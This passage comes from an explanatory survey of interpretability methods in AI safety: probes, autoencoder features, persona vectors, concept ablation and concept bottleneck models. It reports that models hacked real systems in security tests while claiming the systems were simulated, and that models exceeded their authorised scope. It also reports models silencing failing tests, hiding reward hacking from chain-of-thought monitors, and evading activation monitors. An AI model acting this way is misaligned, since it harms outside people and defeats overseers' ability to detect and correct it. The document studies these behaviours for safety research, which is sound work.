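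Later studies are more favourable. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained linear classifiers on autoencoder features to score every token for reward hacking. The classifiers worked on several families of models that had learned to hack through additional training. This shows that features can be used to detect reward hacking while the model is still writing, but not that they work better than raw activations.

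Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, address a weakness of ordinary autoencoders, which describe each token separately and don't carry information from one token to the next. They give each feature a memory:

hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ

Here aₜ is the feature's strength at the current token, hₜ is the value the autoencoder uses to reconstruct the activation, and λ is learned separately for each feature. After ten tokens, a feature with λ = 0.5 has lost 99.9% of an earlier signal, while one with λ = 0.999 has lost 1%. In two small models, most features lost earlier signals quickly, and a few slower ones tracked the wider context, such as the subject of the text.

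Luo and colleagues then used the slow features to monitor for prompt injections. The features kept the injection detectable over long contexts, and changing them changed a monitor's judgement. This use is more promising than the earlier ones because an injection may occupy one sentence and affect everything that follows. However, the features' memory has the same form as the moving average in Anthropic's probes, so some of the benefit may not require an autoencoder.

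Features are still more useful than probes when nobody knows what to look for. To train a probe, someone must name the property and collect examples of it, which an investigator facing unexplained behaviour cannot do.

### Investigating an incident

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which a model has to break into a fictional company's system and find hidden text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public collection from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

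Anthropic first reviewed about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents. After finding a fourth that this review had missed, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages, much like using a probe to select inputs for a classifier. A scan that took little compute flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then read those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

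In the first public account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic largely took the models' written reasoning at face value. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic reported that the model believed this. In September, after a longer investigation, the company withdrew that claim and said it should not have relied only on the model's statements about its beliefs.

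Much of the new evidence came from the model's behaviour. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also edited the transcript at a point shortly before the model committed to the PyPI plan and let it continue from there. With stronger signs that the system was real, the model mentioned that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but its actions barely changed. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route.

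Anthropic then used two readouts to look for doubts the model had not written down. The template lens, which gives single words, showed words like "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences. Natural language autoencoders described the environment as real for 44 of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly called it simulated, counting only cases where the surrounding text did not suggest it was real.

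Neither result shows that the model believed the systems were real. The evidence it saw came from real systems, and an activation could encode that evidence without affecting the model's conclusion. The descriptions could also be wrong, as such descriptions often are. Repeating the count on a test with simulated systems would show how often the autoencoder wrongly describes an environment as real.

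Anthropic set a stricter standard for the model's answers to follow-up questions. It generated five sets of descriptions for each answer, and counted the answer only if at least three sets mentioned rationalisation at ten or more tokens. Of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, 103 (4%) met this standard. Anthropic notes that the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" might only summarise the text.

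Anthropic made a better comparison for a second model, an unreleased research model that had broken into several other systems. When asked whether it would proceed if it knew its target was real, the model said no in 225 of 300 answers, but carried on anyway in 210 of those. Ten of the 210 showed the rationalisation signal, and Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This difference is some evidence that the signal is specific to answers where the model carried on. However, only 15 answers to that question ended with the model stopping, so even if the signal were equally common among them, there would be about an even chance of finding none.

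Anthropic calls the readouts inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive. It has more confidence in the models' reasoning and answers, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them. An investigation of a separate incident in July supports the broader finding without depending on readouts. In that incident, Mythos 5 attacked people outside a test that the UK's AI Security Institute was running. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own review found the model had used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub. For the institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test and studied the model's actions and explanations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated, and it often attacked even in situations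 where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

Anthropic also replayed three of its own incidents through its monitors, which had not been running during the tests. Its classifiers for cyberattacks would have blocked all three within the first 7,000 tokens, because the instructions describe an attack. When Anthropic used probes to score only the models' actions, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet. The probes detected hacking, which was the assigned task, but could not distinguish authorised targets from unauthorised ones. They would therefore have been effective at blocking attacks by ordinary users but of little use for finding when a security test went wrong.

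Reading the whole transcript, including the chain of thought, should make a monitor better at that distinction, but it can also mislead the monitor. One that Anthropic tried flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's claims that everything was simulated led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. It flagged about 50% with the chain of thought removed.

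## Using internal descriptions to shape training

A developer who has found a direction for reward hacking can use it during training as well as in a monitor afterwards. If the developer penalises the model whenever its activations point along that direction, training could suppress the signal without changing the behaviour, as with b in the toy network. Researchers have therefore looked for less direct ways to use a description. Most of their experiments involve fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.

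### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations for traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (stating invented facts). To derive one, researchers have the model answer the same questions under instructions that call for the trait and under instructions that call for its opposite. The vector is the average activation when the model shows the trait minus the average when it doesn't. Goodfire's direction for reward hacking is also a difference of averages.

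Developers can use the vector to screen training data before any training takes place. They run the model on the answer in each training example and on the model's own answer to the same prompt, then compare the two:

score = v · (average activation on the training answer − average activation on the model's own answer)

If the dot products are 4.1 and 1.2, the score is 2.9, which suggests that the example would push the model towards the trait. The score uses the model's own answer for comparison because some questions, such as a request for a flattering speech, raise the dot product whatever the answer. Screening requires only that v encodes the trait, but even then it could miss examples that teach a trait without displaying it.

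The vector's second use, preventative steering, sounds perverse at first. The developer adds the unwanted trait's direction to the activations throughout fine-tuning and stops adding it when the model goes into use:

activation during training = h + c × v

activation in use = h

Suppose the training answers are sycophantic, and the model can reproduce them only if its activations have a coordinate of 3 along the direction v, where the coordinate is now 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce the 3. If the developer instead adds 3 along v to the activations during training, the weights have nothing to learn along v, and the coordinate returns to 0 once the developer stops adding it. If the developer adds only 2, the weights learn to produce the remaining 1. A real trait may also depend on other directions, which the weights can still learn.

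In *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) tested the method on an unexpected source of hallucination, teaching a model true facts. A model has no prior support for either an unfamiliar fact or an invented one, so learning to state unfamiliar facts may make it more likely to state invented ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts that postdate its original training data, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. They then compared adding the vector during training with subtracting it from the finished model's activations, each time using just enough steering to return hallucination to its original level.

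| | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 93% |
| Vector subtracted while the finished model answers | 37% |
| Vector added during fine-tuning | 79% |

Steering the finished model undid most of what it had learned, whereas steering during training, called preventative steering, lowered performance by 14 percentage points. Preventative steering hardly changed scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and did no visible harm when the training data were clean.

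An MMLU score can't reveal every side effect, however. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked whether the steered models still refused harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught hallucination, with no steering and then with increasing amounts, up to a coefficient of 3:

| Model | Hallucination score at the strongest steering | Harmful requests fulfilled, no steering | Harmful requests fulfilled, strongest steering |
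|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Steering against hallucination left most of the hallucination in place and changed refusals far more. Most of the change in refusals came at low steering coefficients, where the hallucination score was still above 96% on every model. This side effect is welcome but was unintended. When Tang and colleagues steered against sycophancy, the changes were small and their direction differed between safety tests. On Llama, the share of harmful requests fulfilled on one test rose from 8.2% to 11.9%.

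The label "hallucination" may be too narrow for the vector. The two sets of instructions used to derive it may well also differ in how willing they make the model to answer whatever the user asks, and that willingness would produce both invented facts and harmful help. The training data probably matter too. Fine-tuning on the hallucination examples seems to have made the model refuse less often, and the main effect of steering may have been to prevent this. Each result comes from a single run. Tang and colleagues may have suppressed less of the trait because they steered at only one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered at all of them.

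### Removing a concept while the model learns

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, does the opposite of preventative steering. The researcher picks out directions for an unwanted concept and removes them from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning. For a direction r of length 1,

new activation = h − (r · h) × r

With r = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0), the dot product is 3 and the new activation is (3.2, −2.4), whose coordinate along r is 0. Later layers receive nothing along r, so changing the weights to write something there would not improve the model's predictions, and training does not favor such a change.

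Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in general, is a natural test. In the best-known case, models trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, so the models were apparently learning something about the kind of author who would write it.

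In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for a persona subspace in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, their wording could not explain the differences in activations, as it could in a comparison of different answers. The directions found from these differences in four unrelated subjects, including code and sport, overlapped far more than chance would predict.

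After ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples, 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When Nadaf removed the shared directions throughout training, the rate was 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions instead had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These results are good evidence that the model uses these directions.

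It is weaker evidence for a practical training method, because the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the examples. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inoculation Adapters* that anything that prevents learning will prevent emergent misalignment, including a learning rate of zero. They compared methods in nine setups where the training data taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one, the examples gave dangerous advice about extreme sports in French, and a successful method had to produce a model that answered in French without becoming misaligned. On average, preventative steering was among the best of the existing methods and concept ablation did worse, though results varied a lot between setups.

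Riché and colleagues also tried a method that uses no readable description. They trained a small add-on to the weights, called an adapter, on the unwanted trait alone, attached it while the model learned from the mixed data, and then removed it. Versions of this did somewhat better than preventative steering on average, with wide margins of error. Random adapters of the same size had no effect, so the adapter has to contain the trait. Much of the benefit of preventative steering may therefore come from supplying the trait during training, whether or not its form is readable. An advantage of the readable direction is that developers can also use it to screen data or monitor the finished model.

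Ablation has another drawback when the concept is useful. A model learning medicine should not assume that every surgeon is a man, but if a developer removes the concept of sex, the model can't learn which diseases affect women differently. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes restricting how the weights change and leaving the activations alone, so that the model loses only the false association and keeps the concept. Nadaf's results suggest that this is difficult. Applying the same removal to the weight changes instead of the activations left misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without it. However, the two methods find their directions differently, so Nadaf's result does not show that the 2026 paper's method would fail.

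Blocking specific features can also stop working as training continues. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalized increases in a small set of features that controlled misalignment, and reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six subjects without making the models worse at the target task. With prolonged fine-tuning, the misalignment came back, apparently through other features or layers. A developer who monitored only the blocked features would probably have missed this.

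### Probe scores as a reward

The methods so far keep a model from learning something. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) describe how Goodfire instead used probes to teach Gemma 3 12B to retract or correct its own false claims, which it had not been doing. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A program can score mathematics or code, but checking a factual claim takes a strong model with web search, which is expensive when training involves a huge number of claims.

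Prasad and colleagues paid for such checks once, using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to label a set of examples, and trained probes on Gemma's activations to imitate the labels. Training then went as follows:

1. Gemma answers a question at length. One probe finds the factual claims in the answer and another estimates how likely each one is to be invented.
2. For a suspicious claim, Gemma decides in a separate exchange whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes the appropriate text.
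3. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads that text. A probe on the copy's activations estimates the probability that the retraction or correction resolves the error.
4. The reward is this probability multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance, which the original Gemma gives in words. Reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded responses more likely.

The most important choice in step 3 is to have the reward probe read a frozen copy of the model. Training cannot change that copy, so the model can raise its score only by changing the text it writes. If the probe read the activations of the model in training, that model could also raise its score by changing its activations so that bad corrections scored well. Goodfire says this is why the model doesn't learn to evade its monitors. The probes in step 1 do read the model in training, but their scores are not part of the reward.

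The finished system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. This figure combines three effects:

- 10 points came from the model inventing less in the first place.
- 35 points came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more careful.
- 13 points came from the errors that the corrections resolved.

The 58% reduction also depends on generating 32 candidate corrections for each suspicious claim and using the probes to choose among them. Much of the reduction doesn't require training on features. The original Gemma achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, about as much as the trained model did without inserting them. Using the probes to compute rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web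 search would have cost about $344,000.

The probes also captured information that was missing from Gemma's own grades. Picking the best of 256 corrections by probe score succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than picking by the grades Gemma gave when asked.

Several checks suggest that the model learned the intended behaviour rather than just how to satisfy the probe. It made as many factual claims as before, about 63 per answer, so it had not become vague. Gemini, which can look facts up, found fewer false claims. But Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes, so a systematic mistake in its labelling would count as success in both training and evaluation. Prasad and colleagues audited samples by hand for this reason. The reward probe also chose equally good corrections whether it read the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's. If training had disguised the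 trained model's activations, those choices should have been worse. But training put little pressure on the model to disguise them, so this check supports using a frozen copy but doesn't show what would happen without one. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that the model might learn to evade the probe with longer training.

Using a frozen copy also limits what a developer can reward. Its activations represent how the original model processes the text, which is enough to judge a correction. They contain information about the intentions of the model that wrote the text only if those intentions show in the writing. To detect a hidden motive, the probe would have to read the activations of the model being trained, and that model could then learn to change them.

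### Training on reflections the model never writes

Counterfactual reflection training is based on a prediction about the J-space, which holds the concepts that a model is disposed to put into words. If a model reasons silently with things it could say, changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there, even when nobody asks it to comment. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this prediction on Claude Haiku 4.5.

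The researchers took 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's training environments, let the model work on each, cut the transcript off at a random point, and inserted a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model then wrote a reflection, with 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution (a document describing how Claude should behave) included in its prompt. In one transcript, the model had silenced a failing test by making a function do nothing, and in its reflection it called this deceptive. The researchers then removed the principles and fine-tuned the model to produce the reflection from the transcript and question alone.

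The loss covers only the words of the reflection, so training never rewards an honest action. Training can still change how the model processes the transcript, because attention copies information from earlier positions to later ones. If the activations at the point of deception already represent "honest", the reflection is easier to predict, so training strengthens the computation that produced that representation. The concept may then also be present when the model works without interruption.

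Two benchmarks measured the effect by scoring the model from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest), without asking it to reflect. In the first, an agent has failed to find a software bug, planted one itself, and must now summarise its progress. In the second, the model plays a professional with secret instructions to mislead, such as a legal assistant who exaggerates risks to win larger fees. Training lowered the score from 0.25 to 0.07 on the first and from 0.38 to 0.05 on the second. After training, words like "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" were also more common in lens readouts taken before the model had written anything.

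To find out whether these concepts caused the improvement, the researchers ablated the lens vectors of the ethical words that had increased most, 176 for the first benchmark and 63 for the second. They did this in the original model as well:

| | Original model | Trained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Planted bug, with ablation | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
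| Secret instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Secret instructions, with ablation | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

On the planted bug, the ablation removed five-sixths of the improvement and had no effect on the original model, so the effect is specific to what training added. For the second result, the trained model kept about three-quarters of its advantage over the original model when both had the same ablation. The ablation raised the trained model's score by 0.18, about half of the gain from training, but it also raised the original model's score by 0.10. The researchers suggest that the remaining advantage depends on concepts outside their word list or on changes that the lens doesn't capture.

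The experiment is unusually good evidence that the lens describes the model accurately, because the researchers used it to predict the effect of a training method that few people would otherwise have expected to work. But the method might also work for another reason, since ten thousand thoughtful passages about honesty might make a model more honest wherever they appeared in its training. Researchers could test this by placing the same passages after unrelated transcripts. If placement doesn't matter, the model should improve just as much.

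Nanda's objection to the blackmail test also applies here, because removing the vector for "honest" makes the model less likely to write that word. On the planted bug, most of the improvement came from outright admissions. The ablation may have partly suppressed the words for an admission rather than the thought behind it.

### When a monitored signal becomes a target

Reflection training changes how strong a lens readout is as evidence. The word "ethical" appeared in the original model's readouts without anyone training for it, but it appears in the trained model's readouts partly because developers rewarded a disposition to talk about ethics. Behaviour also improved in these tests, but a model could learn to talk about ethics better than it learns to act ethically, and an auditor who looked only for the word would not notice.

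This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The clearest recent figures concern written reasoning and come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a small experimental training run, a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's chain of thought as well as to its solutions. Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause.

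Suppose the number of hacks grew by the same 26%:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A monitor that caught every hack mentioned in the reasoning would have reported a 10% decline, whereas one that only counted suspicious words would have reported a 61% decline. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

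The same thing can happen with activations. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) summarizes earlier findings that models trained against an activation monitor can learn to evade that particular monitor while continuing the behaviour it was meant to detect. But Google's percentages do not apply to activations, because the two signals differ in how much a model loses by suppressing them.

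A model can often leave a sentence out of its reasoning and still carry out the plan, since its layers can do some of the reasoning without writing it out. An activation that later layers depend on is harder to remove without changing the behaviour. If a probe reads such an activation, penalising its score might reduce the misbehaviour, at least until further training brings it back by another route, as seems to have happened in *BLOCK-EM*. If the probe reads only a correlate of the misbehaviour, like b in the toy network, the model can suppress the correlate and still misbehave. Before training on the probe's score, a developer would need to intervene on the probe's direction to find out which case applies.

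In another respect, a penalty on activations is easier to game than a penalty on text. Reinforcement learning finds which words are penalized only by trial and error. A probe is a simple formula, so a developer can calculate exactly how to change each weight to lower the probe's score, and training that uses this calculation will very quickly find the easiest way to do so. Google's run is therefore good evidence that the danger is real, but poor evidence about how fast or how completely a probe would fail.

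### Which signals to leave out of training

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on the process that produced it or on any tool for analysing that process. Developers use such tools to detect problems, and training on a tool teaches the model to defeat it. This absolute rule is easy to check and leaves no room for a developer under commercial pressure to make an exception.

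Nanda disagrees in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), seeing no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals. Nanda thinks whether training on internals is acceptable depends on facts that nobody yet knows. Training on outputs has the same weakness, since a model can learn to produce outputs that look good to its graders. Training on a description of the internals might sometimes be harder to game.

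How a developer uses the description also matters. Goodfire's *Intentional design* argues that many attempts to use interpretability in training fail because they work against what the model is learning from the data. A penalty on a readout does this, because training on the data still reinforces the behaviour. Preventative steering removes much of the training pressure towards the trait, and using a frozen copy means that training doesn't reward the model for disguising its activations. I expect both to damage later monitoring less than a direct penalty would, but the experiments above hardly test this.

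Nanda thinks the best objection is that developers need interpretability as a test set. Researchers keep some examples out of training so that they can check what a model has learned, and they could keep lie detectors and other auditing tools out for the same reason. A commenter on Nanda's post makes this argument specifically against Goodfire, and objects to the idea of selling such training methods to the leading AI companies. If training on internals made models more useful but not safer, competition could push every developer to adopt it, and auditing tools would become less reliable while models became more capable.

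*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) takes a position in between. Training on the chain of thought may make it unreliable as evidence, but this can still be reasonable if other reliable methods remain. The serious mistake would be to train on all of them. This seems right to me as far as it goes, but it implies that the methods' independence matters more than their number. Two probes trained on the same labels at the same layer will probably read nearly the same direction, so training on one would make the other unreliable too. A frozen probe for factual errors and an audit that edits transcripts to see whether a model's behaviour changes have much less in common.

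A monitor can become less reliable even when its signal is kept out of the training loss. A developer who trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on a held-out monitor has still selected for a good score, though far less strongly than thousands of training steps would. Unrelated training can also shift the internal direction that the monitor measures. Developers can test for both problems by using the new model's training recipe to train models that deliberately misbehave, then counting how many the monitor still detects.

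## Building networks whose internal steps are readable

A developer can constrain a network's design so that some of its internal steps have a known meaning or are simple enough to trace. Researchers have done this either by making the output depend on a list of named concepts or by removing most of the connections between neurons. The methods covered so far instead describe a network after training or adjust how an ordinary network learns.

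### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model scores its input for a set of named concepts and then computes its output from those scores alone:

c = g(x)

output = f(c)

Here x might be an X-ray of a knee. The network g scores each concept, such as "bone spur", and f, usually much smaller, turns the scores into a grade for how severe the arthritis is. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this older idea for modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They resized one layer to have one neuron per concept and trained those neurons to match labels people supplied.

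Suppose the second step is

severity = 2 × (bone spur) + 1 × (narrow joint space)

and g gives the two concepts scores of 0.9 and 0.2. The severity is then 2.0. A radiologist who sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image can change 0.9 to 0, and the severity falls to 0.2. The correction takes full effect because the image has no other route to the output. With a probe on an ordinary network, changing the probe's score would do nothing, since the network does not use the probe.

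Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores. In joint training, g and f learn together from a loss that combines errors on the concepts and the final answer. The table compares these three methods with an ordinary network on X-rays graded from 0 to 3 for severity and on photographs of 200 bird species.

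| Training | Typical error in X-ray severity | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.44 | 17.5% |
| Joint | 0.42 | 19.9% |
| Sequential | 0.42 | 24.3% |
| Independent | 0.44 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, probably because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. It did reduce accuracy on the birds. Replacing only two of the ten X-ray scores with their true values lowered the error to about 0.3. The concept models were also more accurate than the ordinary network when the researchers pasted each bird species onto one kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, and the joint model misidentified 48%.

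### How a concept score can carry the answer

These benefits depend on each score measuring the concept it is named for. Leakage occurs when a score carries extra information about the answer and f uses it. The original design allows this because it passes f a number rather than a yes or no, an approach that *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a soft encoding.

Suppose a model must tell crows from ravens, and its only concept is "black wings", which is true of both. During joint training, g could learn to score every crow 0.91 and every raven 0.93, and f could learn to output "raven" whenever the score is above 0.92. The model would then classify every bird correctly, and its concept scores would look accurate because both round to 1. But the explanation "raven, because of the black wings" would be false, since crows have black wings too.

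Joint training favors this arrangement. The loss on the concept is −ln 0.91 = 0.09 for a crow and 0.07 for a raven, so the difference between the scores has little effect on that loss. If the model had to guess between the species, its loss on the answer would be ln 2, or 0.69, and the hidden signal can remove nearly all of that.

Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If an expert confirms that a crow's wings are black and enters 1, the network wrongly changes its answer to "raven". Koh and colleagues found a similar effect on the X-rays. When they gave the concepts very little weight in joint training, replacing the scores with the true values slightly increased the error. In the crow example, an intervention would confirm that the network uses the score, but the score's label is wrong, as with the probe that appeared to detect French in the toy network.

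*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists two proposed remedies: training the two parts separately, and passing f only a yes or no for each concept. When the parts are trained separately, f learns from true labels, so it can't learn what a difference of 0.02 means. Rounding to a yes or no turns both 0.91 and 0.93 into 1. Either remedy loses the accuracy that came from the leak, which may partly explain why joint training did better on the birds.

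Neither remedy makes g readable. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced concept scores back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful in it. A score for wing colour, for instance, might depend on parts of the picture away from the wing. Correcting a score can also be awkward, because many models use scores with no fixed minimum or maximum. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the usual practice is to enter the 5th percentile of the concept's scores for "no" and the 95th for "yes".

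### Concepts for classifying text

The 2020 method needs people to label every training example for every concept. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) automated this labelling for models that classify texts, for example as favourable or unfavourable reviews. ChatGPT listed concepts for each class, 208 to 476 per dataset. A second model then scored how similar each text was to each concept, and the researchers trained a layer of a language model to reproduce these scores. A final step adds up the layer's scores with learned weights, most of them close to zero.

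On four datasets, accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary fine-tuned model's. But this result depends on correcting the concept scores before training. The researchers set a concept's score to zero if the concept came from ChatGPT's list for one class and the text belonged to another. Without this correction, accuracy was about 3.5 points lower on average.

The correction makes a concept's score depend partly on the classification it is supposed to explain. Suppose "delicious food" is on the list of concepts for favourable reviews, and an unfavourable review praises the food but complains about the service. The correction sets its score for "delicious food" to zero, so the layer learns to activate that concept only if the whole review is favourable. Sun and colleagues asked people whether the texts that most strongly activated a concept matched its name, but this test would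 not expose the problem, because those texts would be favourable reviews that do praise the food.

### Steerling-8B

No fixed list of concepts covers everything a general language model has to represent, though one can be enough for sorting reviews. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) describe a design from their company, Guide Labs, that adds unnamed concepts. A concept module sits between the transformer's last layer and the weights that score the vocabulary. It learns some concepts from labelled text and others without labels.

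The company released a model of this kind, Steerling-8B, in February 2026. It has 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 discovered ones. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report from June, gives the central equation, in which the module splits the final vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k adds up the directions of the named concepts, each multiplied by a strength between 0 and 1, and u does the same for the discovered concepts. The remainder, ε, is whatever they leave out. Since the score of a token is the dot product of h with that token's vector, each concept makes a separate contribution:

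contribution = strength × (concept's direction · token's vector)

If "Japan" has a strength of 0.8 and its direction has a dot product of 5 with the vector for "yen", it adds 4 to the score of "yen". Setting the strength to 0 and leaving the other parts alone lowers the score by exactly 4. This number describes the model's own calculation, whereas with a sparse autoencoder it would describe a reconstruction of the activation.

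However, the remainder weakens the bottleneck. The 2025 design passed only k + u to the output, but in Steerling-8B the three parts always add up to the original vector, so the module doesn't block any information. Guide Labs kept the remainder because small test models did much worse without it, levelling off at about 31% instead of 36% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%. Training randomly switches off parts of the remainder to discourage the model from relying on it.

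To measure how much of a prediction passes through concepts, Guide Labs calculates

share = (|k part| + |u part|) ÷ (|k part| + |u part| + |ε part|)

where each part is its contribution to a token's score. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reported a share of over 84% at the model's release, and the technical report gives 87.6% for the final version. Both figures count named and discovered concepts together, so the share for named concepts alone can't be higher and may be much lower. The measure can also flatter the concepts. If the named concepts contribute 5, the discovered ones −5 and the remainder 1, the share is 10 ÷ 11, or 91%, although the total score of 1 equals the remainder's contribution. Guide Labs has better evidence from removing the remainder after training, which had only a small effect on several benchmarks.

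The discovered concepts need labels after training, just as a sparse autoencoder's features do. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples that turned out to be readable, including British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode characters.

The main risk for the named concepts is leakage. Guide Labs limits it by sometimes replacing the model's concept strengths with the true labels during training, which is a partial form of independent training. In one test, Guide Labs reduced the rate of replacement to zero early on. A judge's rating of how well the concepts' directions matched their names levelled off near 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.7 when half the strengths were still replaced. The models predicted text as well as before, so a developer who checked only prediction quality would have missed the difference.

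Ismail and colleagues call the loss in performance a "fixed tax" because models with and without the module improved at nearly the same rate as they grew. The controlled comparisons are fairly convincing, but Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest models with concepts in the technical report's comparison. It averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six older open models of similar size range from 48.2% to 67.3%. All six used at least twice as much computation as Steerling-8B, and their training data differed, so these scores are weak evidence of how much the module itself reduces performance.

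Control proved harder than one would expect from the equation. To steer generation, Guide Labs adds a concept's direction in earlier layers, so that the model can build a whole passage around the concept. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts tested never became active, however strong the steering was. Describing the concept in the prompt balanced expressing it with writing well better than steering did. Guide Labs attributes this gap to the lack of such interventions in training. Short phases of training with steering improved the results, but the text was still less fluent than with a prompt.

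The module reads only the transformer's final vector, so the earlier layers are as opaque as in any other model. For the sentence about Kyoto, the module could show that a concept such as "money" raised the score of "yen", but not how the model computed which country Kyoto is in. If a model's middle layers represented deceiving the user as an option and no trace of this remained in the final vector, the module would not detect it.

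### Removing most of the connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the steps inside the layers traceable without naming any concepts beforehand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many entries of the residual stream, so training favors keeping concepts separate.

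To measure the effect, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. For each task, they froze as many of the model's units at their average values as they could while the model still reached a set level of performance. The remaining circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

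One circuit decides whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark:

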